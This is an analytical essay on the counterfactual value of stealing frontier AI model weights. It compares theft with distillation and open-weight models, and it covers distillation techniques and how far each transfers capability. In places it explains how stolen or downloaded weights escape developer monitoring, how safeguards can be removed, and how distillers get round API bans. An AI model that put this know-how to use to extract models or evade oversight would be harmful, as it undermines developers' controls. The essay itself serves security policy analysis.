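# What a thief gains by stealing frontier AI model weights when distillation and open-weight models are available

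## Model weights and the other ways to get a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and they mostly keep them on their own servers and charge for access. They most need to guard the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer being able to monitor or stop them. How much harm a theft would do depends on what the thief could have obtained without stealing.

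Suppose that in December 2026 an AI company that answers to a national government breaks into an American developer's network and copies the weights of the best model the developer has on sale. The company could instead have opened accounts, put millions of questions to the model and trained its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a warning from US security agencies that six China-based firms did this. The company could also have studied and copied the developer's published methods, or downloaded a somewhat weaker model for free. The break-in cost money, risked a diplomatic quarrel and will probably lead every American developer to tighten its security. What did the company gain from it that the other options would not have provided?

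The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed public instance of weight theft as of December 2025. However, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. That count is based on press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

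### What weights are and where they come from

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections running from one layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. Everything the model can do comes from a very large number of these small calculations. A trillion weights at two bytes each would fill two terabytes, and in 2024 RAND put frontier models in the terabyte range.

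Training sets the weights in two main phases. In the first, pre-training, the developer feeds the network a huge amount of text and other material, much of it from the public internet. For language, the task is to predict what comes next in a passage. A program measures the error in each prediction, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced it, and adjusts the weights accordingly. After billions or trillions of examples, the network has learned facts, grammar, programming languages and much else. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has broad knowledge but is awkward to use.

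Post-training turns the base model into something people will pay for. The developer may train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and may also let it attempt problems and reward the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). A program can often check answers in mathematics or code, while rewards for tone and helpfulness come from human ratings. In this phase developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. All of this training changes the base model's weights, so the finished weights contain the results of both phases, including the refusals.

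Running a finished model, known as inference, costs far less than making it. RAND lists just two things that someone holding the weights still needs: computing power for inference, and knowledge of the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and connections that the developer chose before training. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an inference cost below half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those figures are two years old, and today's training budgets are much larger. Weights are attractive to steal because the thief avoids the training cost and pays only for inference, which is cheap by comparison, at least for modest use.

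Paying customers don't get the weights. They send text to the model and receive text back through a chat application or an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests to the model. The developer can log and filter this traffic and close accounts, but it has none of these controls over a copy running on someone else's machines.

### What there is to steal

Model weights are one of several things on a developer's network that a thief might want, and these things have quite different uses.

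Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building and training models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, calls them "insights" and includes architectural designs, ways of cleaning data, post-training techniques and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run, but not weights or raw data. According to the study, a thief can use the capability in stolen weights immediately, without further research, while a stolen method gives the thief the capacity to build models and remains useful across several generations of them. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rating technique mentioned above. If a rival had obtained it before its inventors published it, the rival would have had no model to run, but could have made all its own later models much more usable.

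A training recipe is worth little to someone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, whereas weights are useful to anyone who can afford to run them. A well-equipped rival might therefore prefer the recipe, while an intelligence service in a country without an AI industry would want the weights.

RAND points out that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a competitor can assemble much of it independently. Post-training data is probably harder to replace, because it includes problems and worked solutions that developers commission from experts. A thief who steals either kind still has to pay for a training run. The source code for training contains many of the developer's methods in working form, including algorithmic secrets. The code for inference would save a thief some work, but competent engineers could write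 their own.

On most accounts, a thief can learn little from a model's weights alone about how it was made. The files show how many layers there are, how wide they are and how they fit together, but not which data the developer used and in what proportions, which settings the engineers chose, or which experiments failed. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post on attackers' motives, concludes that theft "reveals the model architecture but not much else". Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on the developer's own internal documents, because a thief might extract the secrets by questioning the model. A reader replying to the post doubted that developers leave such material in the training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go slightly further, noting that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, but they don't indicate how many.

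A thief might not have to choose between stealing weights and stealing methods. Weights are bulky, and a developer can confine them to a few well-guarded servers, whereas methods are scattered across laptops, documents, chat messages and people's memories. An engineer can explain some of the most valuable methods in a phone call. Banerjee therefore expects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the methods too. Part of the damage from such a break-in would then come from losing the methods, not the weights.

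### Three routes without a break-in

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one. The copier needs only an account with API access, sends many prompts and trains on the answers. The law is unsettled, and "semi-legal" is a fair description. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that distillation is not theft of a model, since the distiller never obtains the weights or the code. On this view, copyright and patent law fit badly, and a trade-secret claim would very likely fail because any customer can see ordinary outputs. Distillation does often breach the provider's terms of service, and distillers who use false identities to get round a ban may be committing a crime under American computer-fraud law. Developers also distill one another's models. Sokhansanj quotes Elon Musk's courtroom testimony that "generally AI companies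 distill other AI companies". Bengio and colleagues note that distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot by itself surpass the best existing model.

Copying methods takes more work, because the company has to train its own model, with its own chips and at its own expense. In return, it gains both a model and the skill to make the next one. Researchers publish papers, developers describe their models in technical reports, and staff take what they know to new employers. Some ideas are visible in the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Once one company had shown that this worked, others could try to reproduce it. Reading and imitating are lawful, and so is hiring a rival's engineer, unless the engineer brings confidential documents.

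The easiest option is an open-weight model, whose weights anybody may download and run. Under the definition in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such a release usually leaves out the training data and training pipeline, so the common term "open source" is mostly wrong. The downloader can do much the same things as a thief, such as run the weights privately, adapt them to a task or remove their safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Licences sometimes restrict commercial use, but nobody can recall a copy. The important difference from theft is that developers of the strongest models have generally kept their weights private, so the downloader gets a model some way behind the strongest.

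### Whether theft adds much

Opinions differ on how far open-weight and distilled models trail the frontier. Some argue that the gap is small enough for theft to add little, since a thief could use good and mostly cheap substitutes instead. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, reports that OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek released comparable models in early 2025. It says OpenAI and Anthropic then moved ahead, but an update to DeepSeek's open model soon brought it close again. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* credit China's embrace of open weights with closing its gap with the United States. Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models at less than a year.

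Banerjee considers how a thief could make money from a stolen model. The thief could try to sell access to it, but a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the developer had not yet released the model, it could do so and undercut the thief. The thief might instead sell the weights to another government, perhaps for $100 million or more. Banerjee doubts a buyer would pay that much if open models trail by only a couple of months, because the buyer could wait for one to catch up. The thief also cannot make a successor without the methods that produced the model, and a free model may match the stolen one within months.

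This is a good argument about the resale value of a model already on sale, but it doesn't cover other motives on Banerjee's list, including removing a model's safeguards to misuse it and getting a model before its public release.

The opposing camp argues that followers can distil only models they can query and download only models somebody has released, so neither route gets them past the public frontier, and developers' best models may be well beyond it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. These sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But there is some public evidence to support them. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for more than 150 years when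 one of Anthropic's mathematicians proved it with the help of a Claude model that the company had not released.

An unreleased model could be worth most to a thief as a research tool. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that speeds up AI research fivefold. A lagging country that stole it could use it for its own research and might overtake its rivals. Banerjee thinks the model might not be especially valuable without such a speedup, so this part of the case depends on how much current internal models speed up research.

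The same camp distrusts the benchmarks, fixed sets of scored questions or tasks, that make followers look close. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese models come nearer to American ones on science and coding benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Verified than on tests of abstract puzzle-solving such as ARC-AGI. If followers pick up the tested skills faster than general ability, a small gap in scores may hide a larger gap in use. The paper cautions that distillation could produce this pattern, but so could a decision by Chinese developers to focus scarce resources on skills that earn money, and outsiders cannot tell which is the cause. Either way, the free models are a close substitute for a thief who wants a coding assistant, but probably not for one who wants broad ability on unfamiliar problems.

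The two camps could both be right, because they largely have different thefts in mind, one of a model that any customer can query and the other of a model that nobody outside the company has seen. They still disagree about how long an internal model's lead lasts. If developers sell their internal models within a few months, the lead is short, and a rival willing to wait can distil each model once it is released. But Mills also reports a debate over whether companies should stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. If they did, rivals would be unable to distil the strongest models.

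## How to work out what a thief gains

A thief's counterfactual gain on a given date is the capability of the stolen model minus the capability of the best model the thief could have had by then without stealing. That alternative is the strongest model the thief could have trained itself, distilled from a rival's answers, or downloaded for free. A company that already owns a model better than any open-weight one should compare the stolen weights with its own model.

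Let S be the capability of the stolen model and A(t) the capability of the best alternative t years after the theft. The gain is S − A(t) while that is positive and zero afterwards, because a thief with something better can stop using the stolen model. The alternative must be the one that would have existed without the theft, so if the thief uses the stolen model to train a better model of its own, that improvement counts toward the gain.

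Working out what a thief gains also requires a scale for capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. The zero and the units are therefore arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

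### The simplest case

Suppose that frontier capability rises by g points a year and that the best alternative is always L years behind. Suppose also that the thief steals the best model on sale, has it running the same day and never improves it.

If the frontier and the alternative (a distilled or open-weight model) both improve by g points a year, and the alternative is L years behind, then the stolen model is gL points better on the day of the theft. The stolen model doesn't improve after that, so the gain after t years is g(L − t), which reaches zero when t equals L.

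The total gain depends on both the size of the opening gap and how long it takes to close. On a graph, the gap falls in a straight line from gL to zero over L years. The total gain is the area under that line, a triangle with height gL and base L, which is ½gL². It is measured in point-years, so being two points ahead for six months counts the same as being one point ahead for a year, which is one point-year.

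Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The cases below use that rate for g and round numbers for the lags. They illustrate the formula and are not estimates of any real theft.

| Case | Gain at the start (points) | How long it lasts | Total (point-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on sale, alternative 4 months behind | 4.7 | 4 months | 0.78 |
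| Best model on sale, alternative 8 months behind | 9.3 | 8 months | 3.1 |
| Model stolen 3 months before release, alternative 4 months behind | 8.2 | 7 months | 2.4 |
| Best model on sale, alternative 4 months behind, 2 months to get it running | 2.3 | 2 months | 0.19 |

If followers trail by eight months rather than four, the thief's total gain quadruples, because the thief starts twice as far ahead and stays ahead for twice as long. Doubling the pace of progress would only double the gain.

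Stealing a model before its release adds the remaining months to the lag. If the alternative still trails the public frontier by four months, a thief who takes a model three months before release gets a seven-month lead over the alternative. The total gain is about three times as large as from stealing a released model. The claim that unreleased models are the ones worth stealing rests on this calculation.

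Delay reduces the gain, because the alternative keeps improving while the thief finds chips and gets the software to work. For a thief who starts with a four-month lead, a two-month delay halves both the height and the base of the triangle, leaving a quarter of the total, and a four-month delay leaves nothing. If E is the time before release and d is the delay, the total is ½g(L + E − d)², provided the sum in brackets is positive.

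Epoch AI gives a rough way to interpret a gain of 4.7 points. When it launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On that conversion, the thief in the first row starts with a model that can handle tasks nearly twice as long as those the alternative can handle. This estimate is uncertain because the relationship may well have changed since the launch.

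### How well the assumptions hold

Epoch AI compared two two-year periods and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the later one, with the change in April 2024. For models without step-by-step reasoning, Epoch AI puts the older trend at only 6 points a year. At that rate, a four-month lag is worth 2 points at the start and 0.33 point-years in all. The same lag now leaves a follower more than twice as far behind.

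A measured lag in months also doesn't convert neatly into points. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. The formula turns four months into only 4.7 points.

Much of the mismatch comes from how Epoch measures the lag in months. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent frontier model that is not significantly better. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts the open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a generous test. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months, or 7 points at a rate of 14 points a year.

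Uneven progress probably explains the rest. Between 11 December 2025 and 23 April 2026 the best score rose from 155.1 to 161.7, a rate of about 18 points a year. The alternatives would have been unusually far behind for a thief who stole the weights at the end of such a spurt.

The gap in points is a better starting figure for a thief's gain than the lag in months, because it compares the two models directly. If the alternative starts 8 points behind and improves by 14 points a year, it catches up in about seven months, and the thief's lead over that time adds up to 2.3 point-years. That is three times the result of assuming a four-month lag. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which gives a gain of about 1.8 to 4.3 point-years.

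The smooth triangle can be checked against Epoch's past scores. Suppose a thief had stolen GPT-5 on its release day, 7 August 2025, and had no alternative except open-weight models. The best of these, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 144.8, about 5 points behind. At 14 points a year, the gap would have closed in four and a half months, for a total gain of about 1 point-year. In fact, no open-weight model passed 150 until April 2026, more than eight months later, and adding up the gap day by day gives roughly 2.5 point-years. Open models improved in jumps, and over that period their average pace was about half the assumed one. Each score has a margin of error of two or three points, so the total is rough. A thief with a good model of its own would have gained less.

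The thief might also improve the stolen model, for example by training it further on its own data. If the thief adds h points a year, the gap closes at g − h points a year, and the total becomes g²L² divided by 2(g − h). With h at 7, half the frontier's pace, the gain in the four-month case lasts eight months and totals 1.6 point-years, twice the original figure. If h equaled g, the gain would not shrink. Few thieves could keep up a pace near g for long, and any that could would probably already be strong developers, with a better alternative to subtract. The triangle doesn't cover gains that compound as the stolen model speeds up the thief's own research.

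### When harm comes in steps

The formula treats every point as worth the same. Epoch warns against reading the index that way, because the scale is linear by construction but each point need not add the same amount of what people care about. Some dangerous uses may be impossible below a certain level of skill and practical above it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says that, in misuse, a single capability can unlock one or more whole paths to harm. AI developers plan around such jumps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how they set "enabling capability thresholds", levels at which a model without extra safeguards could make extreme harm possible.

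Suppose that some harmful use becomes practical at a capability T. However many points the thief gains, the theft adds to the danger from that use only if the stolen model has reached T and the alternative has not. The thief then has the dangerous ability L − (S − T)/g years before the alternative reaches T. In the four-month case, this head start is a little over three months if T is one point below the stolen model's capability, and about 17 days if T is four points below.

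This is a serious objection to using point-years for any particular theft. The thief would often gain either nothing or several months of a dangerous ability, and the average would not describe either outcome.

The objection is weaker when nobody knows where the thresholds are, which is usually the case. If a threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, the chance that it falls in the gap between the two models is proportional to gL. When it does, the thief's head start averages L/2. The expected head start is therefore proportional to ½gL², the area of the same triangle as before. If thresholds came every 10 points, a four-month lag would give the thief a 47% chance of getting a dangerous ability early, with an average head start of two months when that happened. An eight-month lag would raise the chance to 93% and the average head start to four months.

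A single index can also hide a jump in one skill. Against Moloch's newsletter *AI Radar #31* reports an Epoch analysis that found Anthropic's Mythos Preview seven months ahead of past trends at exploit development, which means turning a software flaw into a usable attack. Epoch was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. A calculation based on general capability would probably have understated the gain for a thief who wanted the model for exploit development. The same method works with a narrower index if someone has measured both the stolen model and the alternatives on it.

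### Gain to the thief and harm to others

Even a perfect measure of what a thief gains would not measure the harm done. A retailer that stole a frontier model to run its customer service might gain a lot, but most of the loss would fall on the developer. A ransomware gang might gain much less and hurt many more people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) makes a similar criticism of AI companies' safety rules. Industries with established safety practices express risk as the likelihood and severity of harm, while AI developers mostly use capability as a proxy, which leaves out who the attackers are and what else affects whether they succeed.

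Estimating harm from capability requires a model of how an attack would go. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) offers one for cybercrime. It starts from scenarios that each specify a type of attacker, a target and a method, such as ransomware against a small business through a flaw in its public-facing software. It then uses a network of linked probabilities to estimate the risk twice, first assuming that attackers get no significant benefit from AI, then assuming that they all use it fully. The difference is the marginal risk. For a theft, the baseline should instead assume that attackers have the best model they could get legally or cheaply, since that is what the theft improves on.

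The choice of baseline is contentious. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk from a baseline, and lists several baselines that AI companies might use, including human performance, the models of some earlier year and a competitor's current model. Counterfactual gain uses the last kind. This is the right comparison for working out what one theft changes, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the world already is.

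*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that when the baseline includes the riskiest models already available, each new model can look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. A LessWrong post, *Marginal risk is BS*, more bluntly calls marginal risk one more excuse to keep building dangerous systems. A small gain from theft can likewise be bad news, because it may mean that the models criminals can already download are dangerous.

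This reasoning already affects how companies guard weights. Williams and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework lets the company adjust security levels for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. That is sensible if the company can judge the difference well, but Williams and colleagues doubt that this is easy, because companies struggle to measure even their own models. They also say that risk can rise when a second, similar model becomes available, since some harms grow with the number of users and two models with different strengths may do more damage together than either alone. A thief whose gain on the index is almost zero could therefore still get a model that is useful alongside one it already had.

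Harm also depends on how ready the potential victims are. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American lead over China at about seven months and argues that even a short lead matters because it gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences before the same capabilities spread. Suppose a new model can find a class of software flaws, its safeguards stop criminals from using it to do so, and the best alternative will have the same ability in four months. If defenders need three months to fix the flaws, they will finish in time unless the model is stolen, and a theft on the first day would expose them for three months. If they need a year, criminals will have eight months to attack them even without a theft, and a theft on the first day would add four. In this simple picture, the added exposure is the shorter of the lag and the time defenders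 need.

The thief's identity matters too. Bengio and colleagues observe that someone holding stolen weights faces none of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers to deploy their models carefully. The calculation so far also covers only the thief's own gain. Banerjee's list of motives includes publishing the weights for ideological reasons, though he thinks states are unlikely to do this because of the diplomatic consequences. The attacker might gain nothing personally, but everyone who had been relying on an older free model would immediately gain the whole difference in capability between that model and the stolen one.

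## Training on a rival's answers: how distillation works and how much it transfers

For a company that can train its own models, the better distillation works, the less stolen weights add. Distillation transfers some skills, such as contest mathematics, cheaply and almost completely, but it transfers others badly. Researchers disagree about how much of a strong model's ability can come from distillation.

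### From prompts to a trained student

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the answers of another model, called the teacher. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples.

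Distillation starts with prompts, and the choice of prompts largely determines which skills the student model can pick up. A company that wants a better programming model sends the teacher model programming tasks. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates in *How distillation is used today* that such datasets contain around a million prompts. He thinks finding good prompts is now often the hardest part. The most useful ones come with an environment, such as a code repository with tests, where a model can act and a program can check the result.

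Next the distiller sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the responses. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to Chinese developers short of computing power because they pay for an expensive query once and can then train on the answer repeatedly.

The teacher gets some tasks wrong, so where a program can check the results, the distiller usually keeps only the successes. Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh measured the effect of this filtering in *PROOF-Gen*, using τ²-bench, a test of software tool use. The teacher failed 57% of its trials, and two-thirds of those failures were near misses, with most of the steps right. Discarding the failures leaves the student without examples of the hardest tasks, and the same tasks are missing each time the distiller repeats the process.

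Finally, the student trains on the remaining answers through supervised fine-tuning, which makes it more likely to produce each successive word of those answers. The student picks up habits along with skills, which is how Lambert explains why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model.

### Text alone or full probabilities

Training on another model's text is distillation only in a loose sense, because the technique that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015 takes much more from the teacher model than its answers.

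A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Suppose a teacher model is completing the sentence "The patient probably has", and gives 60% to flu, 30% to bronchitis and 5% to pneumonia. In classical distillation the student trains on all of these probabilities, so it learns how likely each possibility is according to the teacher. A student that trains on text gets only the token the teacher picked, which might be "flu".

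If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), classical distillation trains the student to reduce −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over the whole vocabulary. Training on text reduces −log q(x), where x is the one token the teacher picked. Because the teacher picks x with probability p(x), the average of −log q(x) over many answers to the same prompt approaches the classical sum. The student therefore learns the same probabilities from text, but with more noise, so it needs more data. In the example, it would see pneumonia in about one of every 20 answers.

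*Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, gives figures that show how much more storage a model's full output probabilities need than its text. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and one fine-tuning dataset has 270 million output tokens. Storing a probability for every vocabulary token at each output position would take about 35 trillion numbers, or 69 terabytes at two bytes each. The text itself would fill roughly one gigabyte.

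A rival distilling a model through an API gets only the text it produces. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert points out that APIs don't expose what the classical method needs. Developers distilling their own models do have access to it, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that they can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes developers using distillation to shrink large models and to merge several specialist models into one. In *Distilled Pretraining*, Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2026) found that models distilled during pre-training made much better use of extra computing time when answering. A rival can't easily copy that method through an API, but someone who had stolen the weights could.

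### Four uses for a stronger model

CNAS lists four ways in which a rival can use a stronger model's outputs, and answers to copy are only part of it.

In the most general form of distillation, the distiller asks the teacher model to invent scenarios, tasks and solutions. This synthetic data can be used in any phase of training. Developers want it because the internet is finite and the owners of private datasets restrict access to them.

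Reasoning traces are the steps a model writes out before answering. A distiller can use them in pre-training or fine-tuning to teach a student model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Many American developers hide their models' traces for this reason.

In data cleaning, the teacher removes duplicates, junk and subtle errors from text the distiller already has, so the student might never train on a sentence the teacher wrote. Lambert thinks most distillation is fairly harmless work of this type, which uses many tokens to produce a few good ones.

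The fourth use is grading during reinforcement learning. A simple program can confirm that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable judge to tell whether a model has moved a codebase into another programming language without breaking a feature. CNAS expects that using a strong American model as the grader would improve a weaker model's training. Lambert is sceptical because model graders are messy and the strongest ones cost too much to run at the scale of reinforcement learning. Lambert also thinks the grading traffic Anthropic has reported was small enough to be an experiment or a way to start off an in-house grader.

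### What the R1 students kept

The most useful public measurements come from R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 served as the teacher for students built on Qwen2.5 models, which were trained on about 800,000 text examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the students with R1 on three tests. AIME is an American contest for strong school mathematicians, MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token, and R1 has many more parameters in total than it uses for each token.

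| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student, with 32 billion parameters, came within 3 points of R1 on MATH, 7 on AIME and 9 on GPQA. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, still scored 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would get 25%. Counting only the points above guessing, the largest student kept about 80% of R1's performance on GPQA and the smallest kept 19%.

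These scores don't show how much of the students' ability came from R1, since the Qwen models could already do a good deal of mathematics. Epoch AI therefore estimated how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to get the same results. The estimate was several times more for GPQA and at least a hundred times more for MATH.

The saving differed too much between the two tests to generalise from easily, so Epoch AI looked for models that had kept about 95% of their performance across a wide range of skills. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred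 GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses from this that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold. I would be more cautious about using the OpenAI example to judge what a rival could do, because OpenAI has access to its own models' output probabilities and a rival doesn't.

Even with that several-fold saving, followers can still have far less compute than the leading developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation made the followers' compute go four times as far, a tenfold gap would shrink to two and a half times. Epoch AI doubts that the saving ever covers the whole gap for a model with broad abilities, although the saving can be much larger for a company that wants a few narrow skills.

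### How many tokens it takes

Four billion tokens were enough to train the R1 students, and the campaigns Anthropic has reported were far bigger. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, roughly 40 to 100 times the R1 set. Lambert's team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens and would have considered ten times as many very reasonable, so Lambert thinks the Claude data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

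After a second disclosure in June, the total rose to at least 44.8 million exchanges across four firms, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, that would be about 450 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. Both inputs are uncertain, since the exchange counts are Anthropic's own and the tokens per exchange are a guess.

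The volume of outputs is also a rough guide to how much the student gains. Lambert reports many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and the teams behind the leading open fine-tuning datasets have struggled to switch to stronger models.

### With and without reasoning traces

Several experiments from 2026 compare students trained on a teacher's reasoning with students that saw only its answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, as the student and GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as teachers. On GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, the student scored 0.76% before training, 3.43% after training on questions and answers, and 52% to 55% after training on a teacher's reasoning traces. On the harder MATH problems, its score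 rose from 1% to 11% with answers alone and to between 12% and 16% with traces.

The GSM8K gain is large, but the student started below 1%, probably because it had not yet learned to work through a problem and present an answer. Some of the gain would then come from learning the format. On MATH, where the student also needed to be good at mathematics, the traces added at most 5 points.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, put 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 16.4% on 500 MATH problems after training on the teacher's answers and short summaries of its reasoning. It scored 52.4% after training on fuller reasoning text, even though the teacher had not written that text. In another test, training on R1's answers alone lowered a Qwen student's score from 71.2% to 61.0%. Training on bare answers can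 apparently make a student that already reasons step by step stop doing so.

Reasoning traces matter for practical tasks too. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model learned from Gemini 3 Pro to carry out tasks on websites. It succeeded on 41.5% of them when trained on the teacher's full visible reasoning and on 33.6% when trained on none. Truncated reasoning was worse than none, with success rates of 31.0% when each piece was cut off at 500 characters and 26.8% at 250.

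All of these students were small and started from a low level. The same data would probably help a large developer's model less, because that model can already reason well.

### Where transfer falls short

Small student models are bad at storing broad knowledge. A student can learn a method of solving equations from a modest number of examples, but it can't work out a chemistry fact that is missing from its data. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tests that need a lot of recall. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it in every area.

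Skills transfer unevenly even at a fixed model size. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student trained with access only to GPT-5.2's text. Its scores rose by about 21 to 41 points on four mathematics contests, but changed by less than two points on GPQA, a health benchmark and an instruction-following test. The gap can close quickly for narrow skills. NSPDI's *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation*, from the University of Virginia, used just 1,500 papers to improve two Llama models' summaries, with Claude Opus 4.6 as teacher.

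Higher scores after distillation can also hide worse reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited students that had learned medical reasoning from a stronger model. The more capable students gave more correct answers after distillation, but their individual reasoning steps got worse. In a weaker student, both the answers and the reasoning steps improved.

A distiller can also choose prompts that resemble the questions on well-known tests, which can make the gap between its model and the rival's look smaller in test scores than it is in actual use.

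Long tasks add another difficulty. If a student gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error, it will finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 200-step task about 13% of the time. Training on the teacher's successful runs gives the student little practice in recovering, because those runs rarely include the situations that the student's mistakes create.

Reinforcement learning supplies that practice, and distillation helps least directly here. Reinforcement learning makes the steps in successful attempts more likely, so it needs attempts that the student would actually make. Another model's attempts consist mostly of steps the student would rarely take. Lambert notes that generating attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and a developer can't buy the student's own attempts from a rival's API.

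Distillation can still make the start of reinforcement learning cheaper. A student model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the developer pays for about 10,000 attempts per success. If distilled examples raise the rate to once in 100, each success costs a hundredth as much. CNAS describes a cycle in which better fine-tuning lets the student solve harder problems, which produces better data for the next model.

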